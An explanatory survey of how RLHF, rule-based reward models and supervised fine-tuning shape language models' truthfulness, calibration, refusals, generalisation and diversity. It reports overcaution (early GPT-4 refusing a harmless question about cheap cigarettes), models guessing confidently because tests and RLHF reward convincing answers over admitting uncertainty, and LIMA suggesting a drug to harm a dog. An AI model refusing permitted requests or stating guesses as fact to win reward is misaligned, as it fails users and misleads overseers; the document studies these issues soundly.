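According to OpenAI, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with false but familiar answers, but GPT-4 did much better after RLHF. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The saying that you can't is a very probable continuation, but it is wrong. After RLHF, GPT-4 chose the right answer to this question, but it still chose Presley when asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis whose father was an actor (the answer is Perkins). OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.

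Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But in their detailed results they call the improvement small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

The base GPT-4 model was highly calibrated, but OpenAI reports that further training reduced its calibration significantly. The company does not explain why. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D.

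One likely reason is that the training objective changed. Suppose a model is given many two-option questions where the first option is right 70 per cent of the time, and it can't tell which questions are the exceptions. The table compares two policies under the next-token loss and under a score of 1 for each correct answer.

| Probability given to the first option | Average next-token loss | Average score |
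|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The next-token loss is lowest when the policy is calibrated, but the average score rises as the model becomes more certain and peaks at 0.70 when it always picks the first option. A KL penalty limits this shift toward certainty but does not reverse it. This explanation is only a sketch, since GPT-4's reward model scored all kinds of answers, not just multiple-choice letters. Losing calibration matters because calibrated probabilities could help show when a model is guessing.

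### Safety training and rule-based reward models

After RLHF, GPT-4 still answered some harmful requests, such as requests for advice on committing crimes, and it refused or hedged on some harmless ones. OpenAI traces such behaviour to gaps in the instructions it gave labelers while collecting comparisons for the reward model. If the instructions don't describe a good refusal, labelers will judge refusals differently, and the reward model learns an average of their opinions.

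OpenAI's remedy was a second source of reward, which it called rule-based reward models (RBRMs). An RBRM is GPT-4 itself, used as a classifier and working from written instructions without solved examples. It works as follows:

1. The policy produces an answer to a prompt from a set of safety-related prompts.
2. The classifier receives the answer, a rubric written by people and, in some cases, the prompt.
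3. It assigns the answer to one of the rubric's categories, such as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for instance), disallowed content, or a safe answer that does not refuse.
4. The training program turns the category into a reward, which depends on the type of prompt. On harmful requests it rewards refusing, and on requests known to be safe it rewards not refusing.

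This reward supplements the score from the ordinary reward model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI mentions computing optimal weights for the RBRMs but does not publish the weights or the formula.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 refused, saying it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. The later version declined to endorse smoking, then suggested tobacco stores, duty-free shops and discount websites. A rule-based reward model (RBRM) would class the early answer as a refusal, which gets no reward on a safe prompt, and the later one as a safe answer. Like a human labeler, it judges the whole answer, since no single token makes an answer evasive. People write the rubric instead of comparing answers, so they can state a rule once rather than hope that thousands of comparisons will imply it.

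More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk also tried to provoke harmful behavior from GPT-4. OpenAI used their findings in the training data and collected more examples to make the model better at refusing, for example, to explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

OpenAI reports the combined results as comparisons with GPT-3.5:

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
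|---|---|
| Tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content | 82% lower than GPT-3.5 |
| Handling of sensitive requests, such as medical advice, in line with OpenAI's policies | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic output on a standard set of openings | 0.73%, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |

GPT-3.5 had also been trained with RLHF, so these figures compare an older version of the whole process with a newer one. The newer version had a stronger base model, more safety prompts, RBRMs and additional SFT data, and OpenAI did not publish results with any of these removed. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's general preference test, in which labelers chose GPT-4's answer over GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of 5,214 user prompts. Users could still get forbidden content out of GPT-4 with specially constructed prompts, known as jailbreaks, and OpenAI recommended monitoring for abuse in addition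 to training.

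## The argument from truthfulness (2023 to 2026)

In April 2023, John Schulman argued in a talk that supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact, and that reinforcement learning can correct this. Schulman is the first author of the PPO paper. According to Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley, he co-founded OpenAI and led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Goldberg's essay from the same month sets out Schulman's argument at greater length and presents it as the main reason that a model like ChatGPT requires reinforcement learning.

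### How a correct answer can teach guessing

According to the technology site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained network as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to turn that graph into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the network picked up that fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to state a fact it has stored. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", is not in the graph. The answer is correct, but the example trains the network to name a film whose title it hasn't stored. The people who write the examples can't avoid this problem because they don't know which facts the network has stored.

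Goldberg notes that the model might memorise the Han Solo answer, which would do little harm. But developers want fine-tuning to generalise to new questions, and such examples teach the model to make up answers to those too. He limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply to summaries, where the facts are in the prompt, or to stories, where the user wants invention.

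A hypothetical example shows how SFT and reinforcement learning differ. A model with no information about someone's birthday replies "I don't know" with probability 0.10 and otherwise names one of 365 dates at random. In SFT, a demonstrator looks up the birthday and writes it down. In reinforcement learning, a checker scores the dates the model gives. The table treats all dates as a single option and shows the result of one average step of size 1.

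| Training | Probability of "I don't know" after the step |
|---|---|
| SFT on the correct date | 0.083 |
| Score of 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.100 |
| Score of 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", −3 if wrong | 0.160 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model less likely to abstain, even though the demonstrator did nothing wrong. With a penalty for errors, guessing a random date earns −2.99 on average, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. Nobody had to check beforehand whether the model knew the birthday, because its wrong answers showed that it didn't.

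Schulman and Goldberg applied the argument to the small models that developers were then training on ChatGPT's output. Schulman predicted that such models would hallucinate more because they had stored fewer facts than the model they imitated. Goldberg added that they might also learn to answer "I don't know" to questions about facts that they had stored but ChatGPT had not.

Leo Gao had described the problem in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. If a demonstrator knows more than the model, they ask fewer questions than the model should. A model that imitates them has to guess the missing information and act as confidently as someone who had it. Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, because overconfidence lowers the reward, but he warned that a flawed reward causes other problems. He also pointed out that the usual KL penalty penalizes a correction to the model's confidence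 as much as any other change.

### Many phrasings and negative feedback

Goldberg discusses two other arguments for reinforcement learning, which he considers weaker. One is that SFT penalises harmless changes of wording, and that the demonstrator's wording may be harder for the model to learn than an equally good one it already produces. Goldberg is not convinced by this argument.

He finds the argument from negative feedback more convincing. Demonstrations only show a model what to do, so a careless or hostile demonstrator can mislead it by leaving out important examples. If every demonstrated summary has three sentences, the model has no evidence of whether three is a rule. A model that writes its own summaries can produce one with two sentences and have it scored. If the scores are honest, even a hostile teacher can't hide the rule for long. In the policy gradient, this feedback is the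 negative weight on answers that score below the baseline.

Goldberg thinks this is part of the reason for using reinforcement learning, but it matters only if demonstrators leave such gaps. He claims that the argument from truthfulness "provably holds", but his essay contains no formal proof, and only experiments can show whether models generalise from unfamiliar facts in the way he describes.

### When an answer is worth giving

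Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. Suppose these are 1, 0 and −3, and the model has a probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only if p is above 0.75. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t. (They print the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

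| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the expected score of an answer is p, its probability of being right. An answer with even a small chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

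The policy gradient also can't strengthen a reply that the model never produces. Goldberg proposes starting with SFT on some examples of "I don't know" and continuing with reinforcement learning. Schulman divided the work similarly, using imitation to teach a model how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when. This assumes that the network has some internal measure of its own uncertainty, which Schulman thought models had, at least for simple questions. Goldberg worries that either kind of training could make a model say "I don't know" too often.

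### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, to test the claim about SFT. Their questions were about facts from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of solved examples, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

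The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned all the facts, and the unknown ones had considerably reduced its accuracy. The drop was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts learned, at about 0.8 points for each tenth of the dataset they made up.

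The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on the subset for which the base model's most probable answer was correct with every set of solved examples.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best stopping point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
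| Always right before fine-tuning | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44 per cent of the well-known facts wrong. The harm also spread to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, so learning unfamiliar locations could make answers about founders worse. This supports Schulman's claim that training on correct answers can do harm. But stopping training early or removing the unknown facts could prevent most of the harm, and neither requires reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short questions, so the effect on ordinary instruction tuning is uncertain. InstructGPT's supervised baseline went through its demonstrations 16 times, which lies between the two stopping points, but its data was too different for a direct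 comparison.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises other experiments that suggest two different mechanisms. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model faces a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses in its fine-tuning data that involved facts it didn't know, which fits Schulman's account of guessing as a learned habit. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The model may then make errors by repeating newly learned names where they don't belong, without having learned to guess.

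### Demonstrating "I don't know"

If models copy the replies attached to facts they don't know, a developer can change those replies. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers with "I don't know" for the half of a dataset's facts that were unknown to the model, then fine-tuned the model again. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

| At the best stopping point | Original answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
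|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 58.7% |
| Right, among those answered | 43.0% | 61.8% |
| Right, among all questions | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong, among all questions | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Average score with −3 for an error | −1.28 | −0.31 |

The model lost some correct answers but avoided more than half of its errors. Longer training did little damage this time. After 50 passes the model answered 55.6 per cent of the questions and was still right on 61.8 per cent of those. The average score was still negative because the model answered when it had less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. The researchers had counted a fact as known if even one of the 170 answers was correct, and a stricter cut-off would probably make the model abstain more.

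This is a strong objection to Goldberg's claim that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning. Plain SFT taught the model to abstain, and according to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also matched their instruction-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Goldberg could reply that he counts any use of an outside score as reinforcement learning, and that the researchers had to check the model's own answers against the truth before writing the correct labels. The experiment supports him on the need for such checks, but it gives no reason to prefer PPO to SFT on examples chosen using them.

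### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to pretraining. Even a corpus without errors mentions many facts only once, and a model can't work out someone's birthday from a general pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theorem implies that a calibrated base model will hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. Such a model spreads its probability over the possible dates and names one. A model that abstains instead of guessing is no longer calibrated in this sense, so GPT-4's loss of calibration after RLHF is not in itself evidence against Schulman's argument.

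Later training could remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers judge the results by the wrong tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer or requirement as passed or failed and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. OpenAI's summary of the work, *why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores.

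*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini when only accuracy is measured, but o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

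Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives results without and with the safeguard. The share of wrong answers comes from the difference between two scores they report, and the last column applies a penalty of 3 to that share.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Average score with −3 for an error |
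|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | −0.1 → 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | −0.8 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | −0.9 → −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | −0.5 → −0.3 |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, which supports Schulman's assumption that a model's outputs carry information about what it knows. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

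Kalai and colleagues also repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher. But without the safeguard, all four averaged below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Developers train reasoning models like these with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which had evidently not taught them to abstain at the right point. The result does not show that reinforcement learning cannot teach this, since the developers may not have penalised errors in this way during training.

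### Labelers and the cost of an error

The calculation with −3 holds only if the scorer can recognise a false answer. Schulman acknowledged that labelers often lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If labelers mistake half of all false answers for true ones, a false answer scores −1 on average instead of −3, and answering has a positive expected score when confidence is above 50 per cent. If they miss three quarters of the false answers, the average is 0, and guessing has a positive expected score however low the confidence.

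*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists RLHF as a cause of overconfidence because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite evidence that RLHF reduces hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both may be right, because a labeler is more likely to recognise a familiar myth than a wrong birthday. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the facts were in the prompt, so labelers could check the answers against it.

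Another difficulty is that labelers in RLHF rank answers and do not set a penalty for wrong ones. Schulman objected that a reward model trained on rankings does not effectively signal how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores depends on how consistently people prefer one answer to the other, which may have little to do with how harmful an error is. In each row below, most labelers prefer a true answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a false answer, but the probability of being correct above which answering has the higher expected reward varies widely.

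| Prefer a true answer to "I don't know" | Prefer "I don't know" to a false answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 95% | 75% confidence |
| 95% | 95% | 50% confidence |
| 95% | 73% | 25% confidence |

The last row could describe labelers who like definite answers and often miss errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published specification for its models has the same gap, since it ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one without assigning numerical values. In a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can move the result further from what developers want.

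Long answers make the problem harder. Schulman noted that they usually mix true and false statements, and that in an extreme case a hundred lines of code may contain one mistake. If a model is 98 per cent sure of each of twenty independent claims, it has only a 67 per cent chance of getting all of them right. With a penalty of 3 for any error, it would score better by saying nothing. A shorter answer would also have a higher expected score, even if the user wanted the detail. A fairer score would have to count the errors and weigh their importance, which takes labelers more time and knowledge.

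Goldberg hoped to relieve labelers of some of this checking by using the written answers from SFT as references. The model would produce its own answer, and a second model, trained to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, would compare it with the reference. A wrong title for the Han Solo film would lower the model's reward even if the answer would have convinced a labeler. The method works only for questions that already have a reliable written answer.

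## Whether supervised fine-tuning alone is enough (2023 to 2026)

Gekhman and colleagues taught a model to abstain using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on suitable answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that well-chosen examples could replace the rest of the third phase too. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, and used no reward model or reinforcement learning. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

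### A thousand demonstrations

The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and selected 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the finished model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts, and could rate two answers as about equal.

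| Model compared with LIMA | LIMA preferred or equal | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

The last row is the most striking because text-davinci-003 is the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI trained with PPO. But the two models started from different base models, and Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LIMA. Their result shows that a model without RLHF can compete with one that had it, but not how much RLHF would have improved LIMA. The prompts may also have favoured LIMA, since the researchers wrote 230 of them, and in a sample of 50, 43 resembled a training example in format.

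The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. LIMA also beat a model fine-tuned from the same LLaMA on 52,000 automatically generated examples. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 per cent.

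LIMA failed to do what the prompt asked in 6 of 50 cases, and it responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. This fits the suggestion, from the debate over ChatGPT, that RLHF does more to make terrible answers rare than to improve typical ones, although nobody tested whether RLHF would have fixed these faults.

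People's judgements of whole answers also influenced LIMA. The researchers kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question and readers' votes gave it a score of at least 10. They picked the final version of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts, because the next-token loss on held-out text rose while the answers got better. LIMA is therefore better evidence that a model can do without reinforcement learning than that it can do without such judgements.

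A later experiment suggests that the crowd workers may have rewarded style rather than correctness. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. The second did much better at mathematics. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to mathematics problems, it more often preferred the first model's, even though many of those were wrong. A judge can evidently prefer an answer for its style even when the question has one correct solution. The same weakness could inflate preference results for models trained with RLHF, including InstructGPT's 73.4 per cent.

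### Practice without preferences

Another argument for SFT comes from Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, a later family of models. In a figure showing the reward model's scores for successive versions of the chat model, the version fine-tuned on annotators' demonstrations already scores close to the RLHF versions and far above the weakest model shown. Much of RLHF's gain may therefore come from training the model on its own output, which reduces exposure bias, and little from exceeding the demonstrators.

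RLHF can exceed the demonstrators only if the reward model is accurate enough and the demonstrations leave room for improvement. Careful demonstrations leave less room. The figure can't settle whether supervised fine-tuning alone is enough, because it shows a reward model's scores rather than people's choices, and even a small difference in score can correspond to a clear preference. It also can't be used to separate practice from preference.

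A more direct test would let a model practise on its own answers without any human comparisons. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, came close to this. Their model produces eight answers to each prompt, and a program scores each by its similarity to the written answer that SFT would have imitated. To do so, a second network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If E(y) is the embedding of the model's answer and E(y\*) that of the written one, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

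r = E(y) · E(y\*) / ( |E(y)| |E(y\*)| )

A good paraphrase of the cactus answer should score close to 1 even if it shares few words with the original. Goldberg had proposed using written answers in much the same way, but he wanted a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, rather than a general measure of how similar they are.

Wang and colleagues tested three base models on two datasets of 100,000 examples each. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts, one model with 7 billion weights won 21.0 per cent of comparisons after SFT, 26.3 per cent after RLSR and 30.7 per cent after SFT followed by RLSR. The last two figures show that training a model on its own answers can help even when people haven't compared any answers.

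However, the embedding network supplies information that the demonstrations lack, namely which wordings have similar meanings. Wang and colleagues also did not run RLHF on the same models. Their results make the exposure-bias explanation more plausible, but they can't show how much of RLHF's gain it accounts for.

### Prompts unlike the training data

LIMA's supporters can point to good answers on familiar kinds of request. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N, and also tested the models on inputs that differed from the training data. RLHF generalised better than SFT to these unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs. The experiment is especially relevant to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it tests RLHF itself.

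*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports a similar contrast on tasks that a program can check. In one task, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13.

Suppose the cards are 5, 4, 7 and a jack. The jack counts as 10 under the training rule, so (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24 is a solution. Under the new rule it counts as 11, so the same calculation gives 26 and the model has to find another solution, such as 5 × 4 + (11 − 7). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than models trained with SFT under the new rule, and also when the appearance of visual tasks changed. But the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already been through SFT, which was needed to make the output format stable.

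SFT's apparent memorisation may be due more to the training data than to the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of it to using the same instructions throughout training. If every prompt states that a jack is worth 10, a model can reach a low loss without learning to read the rule. With varied instructions and worked reasoning added to the answers, plain SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

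*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) supports this with a theorem that, in a simplified model, SFT generalises if the solution methods needed for new problems occur often enough in the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and it also tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. These results help a developer who can anticipate what users will ask and collect examples of it. OpenAI could do this only roughly for InstructGPT because users could type whatever they liked.

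*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) followed two models through SFT and then PPO on the card game. The table gives the percentage of games solved under the changed rule.

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion weights | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

Performance under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while performance under the training rule kept rising. PPO recovered about three quarters of the performance Llama had lost and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model surpassed its earlier peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that too much SFT has damaged. If SFT went on too long, PPO could no longer repair the damage.

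They also looked for the cause in the weights. Singular value decomposition describes a weight matrix by a set of directions and how much the matrix stretches its input along each. Both kinds of training rotated the directions but barely changed the amounts of stretching. Resetting some of the directions recovered 70 to 80 per cent of the performance under the new rule. The general conclusion is tentative because the experiment involves one game and low success rates, and the draft still contains notes on unfinished work. Even so, the experiment suggests that a comparison with an overtrained SFT model can make reinforcement learning look better than it is.

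This objection seems to apply less to InstructGPT's win over its supervised baseline. The baseline had much more supervised fine-tuning than the model PPO started from, but people's ratings had improved with the longer training. The customers' test prompts also resembled the training prompts, whereas the card game was tested with a changed rule.

### Forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that a model loses less of its earlier abilities when it learns from its own answers than when it learns from demonstrations. One possible reason is that training on demonstrations can change the model more than the task requires.

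Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but the model gives one a probability of 0.20 and the other 0.02, and a demonstrator happens to write the second. SFT moves the probability to that answer, a change of 3.9 by the measure used in the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers and mostly strengthens the more common one, so it can reach a perfect score with a change of only 1.5 to 1.6. A smaller change on one prompt is likely to affect fewer of the model's answers to other prompts.

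A formula in a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point more generally. It rewrites the SFT gradient for a demonstration y\* as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log p(y\* | x) = E[ (1 if y = y\*, otherwise 0) / p(y | x) × ∇log p(y | x) ]

SFT is therefore a policy gradient in which every answer scores 0 except the demonstration, which scores 1 divided by its probability. A demonstration with a probability of 0.5 scores 2, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 1,000. SFT thus gives more weight to demonstrations that the model is less likely to produce. One remedy Jiang and colleagues describe is to multiply each token's loss by the token's probability.

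Wang and colleagues' results offer some evidence of forgetting. The table shows scores for their Llama model with 8 billion weights. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge in many subjects, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.4 | 57.0 | 65.0 | 57.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.0 | 23.1 | 32.7 | 24.3 |
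| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 68.2 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 46.3 |

SFT lowered the model's scores on both knowledge tests, and RLSR hardly did. Many of RLSR's wins over SFT came from preserving the base model's ability in this way. Reinforcement learning after SFT did not restore the lost knowledge, unlike in the card game, where Jin and colleagues observed a recovery. The comparison is flawed, however, because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times higher for SFT than for RLSR on this model, and larger updates could themselves cause more forgetting.

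### Diversity

The change of objective that may have worsened GPT-4's calibration also affects diversity. The next-token loss trains a model to produce every kind of answer that its demonstrators produce. RLHF trains it to maximize the average score, which doesn't fall if the model always gives the same one of two equally good answers. Kirk and colleagues found lower diversity after RLHF, as this difference would lead one to expect.

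Experiments on mathematics show the same pattern. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that SFT and reinforcement learning both made a model's answers less diverse, reinforcement learning much more so. With many attempts at each problem, the reinforcement-learning model solved fewer problems than the SFT model. Reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt by concentrating its answers on solutions it already produced.

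SFT can also narrow a model if it goes on too long. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three stages of SFT on mathematics. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and the last column is the sum of two percentages from the paper.

| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Solved at the first attempt | Solved in at least one of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
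| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The extra SFT slightly improved results on the first attempt but worsened them over several attempts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

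A loss of diversity doesn't matter when someone asks for the capital of France, because the answer should be the same every time, but it does when someone is brainstorming names for a company. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted.

### Checked answers and human judgements

Apart from Kirk and colleagues' work, most of this evidence comes from tasks with automatic checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. The checker for the card game is always right, whereas a reward model is less reliable, especially on answers unlike those that people compared. So reinforcement learning's success in the card game does not show that RLHF will generalise equally well.

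The findings about practice carry over more easily, because they depend on where the answers come from rather than on who scores them. With either kind of reward, the policy gradient can only strengthen answers the model produces, tends to favour the ones the model already gives often, and does nothing to preserve variety among equally good ones.

The benefit of a reward may not carry over from one kind of task to another. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained medical models on multiple-choice questions, where a program checked the final letter of the answer, and on open questions, where a language model judged which points in a rubric each response covered. A rubric is a list of points that a good response should cover. Training on the multiple-choice questions alone greatly improved multiple-choice results but did little for open answers, and training on the rubrics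 alone did the reverse. Rewarding a correct final letter evidently does little to improve how well a model explains a diagnosis, which is the kind of quality that the reward model in RLHF is supposed to judge.

### Whether the second phase can be skipped

Starting reinforcement learning from the base model, without demonstrations, can be difficult because the base model may give only bad answers to a prompt. If all the answers get the same score, the policy gradient is zero, whatever that score is.

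Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a limit on the size of the gradient of J, the average score for a prompt:

|∇J| ≤ 6 L γ s^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the answer, γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and s is the standard deviation of the scores across the model's answers. If s is close to 0, so is the gradient, a limit that SFT does not have.

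Suppose a good answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. The table shows how strongly each method raises the logit of the good answer when all other answers are treated as a single option.

| Probability of the good answer | Standard deviation of scores | Push from reinforcement learning | Push from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
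| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.210 | 0.700 |

At a probability of 0.001, the SFT gradient is about a thousand times larger than the reinforcement learning gradient. Once the probability reaches 0.30, it is only about three times larger, so even a short SFT phase can make reinforcement learning much more effective.

The weak gradient is a separate problem from the difficulty of finding a good answer by sampling. Razin and colleagues showed this with classification tasks that had few enough labels to score them all and compute the exact gradient. Even then, reinforcement learning made hardly any progress where the model initially gave all its probability to wrong labels, while SFT quickly reached the maximum score. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem in text generation, because it also magnifies the updates from all the other prompts.

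They then examined seven text-generation datasets and found many prompts of this kind in three. The pretrained models often continued the prompt instead of doing the task, as GPT-3 did with questions. One of these datasets consists of questions about stories. On it, SFT on 1 per cent of the written answers, with 40 per cent of the usual training steps, was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full SFT. These experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback, but they suggest that a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning may need far fewer demonstrations than the 13,000 that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT.

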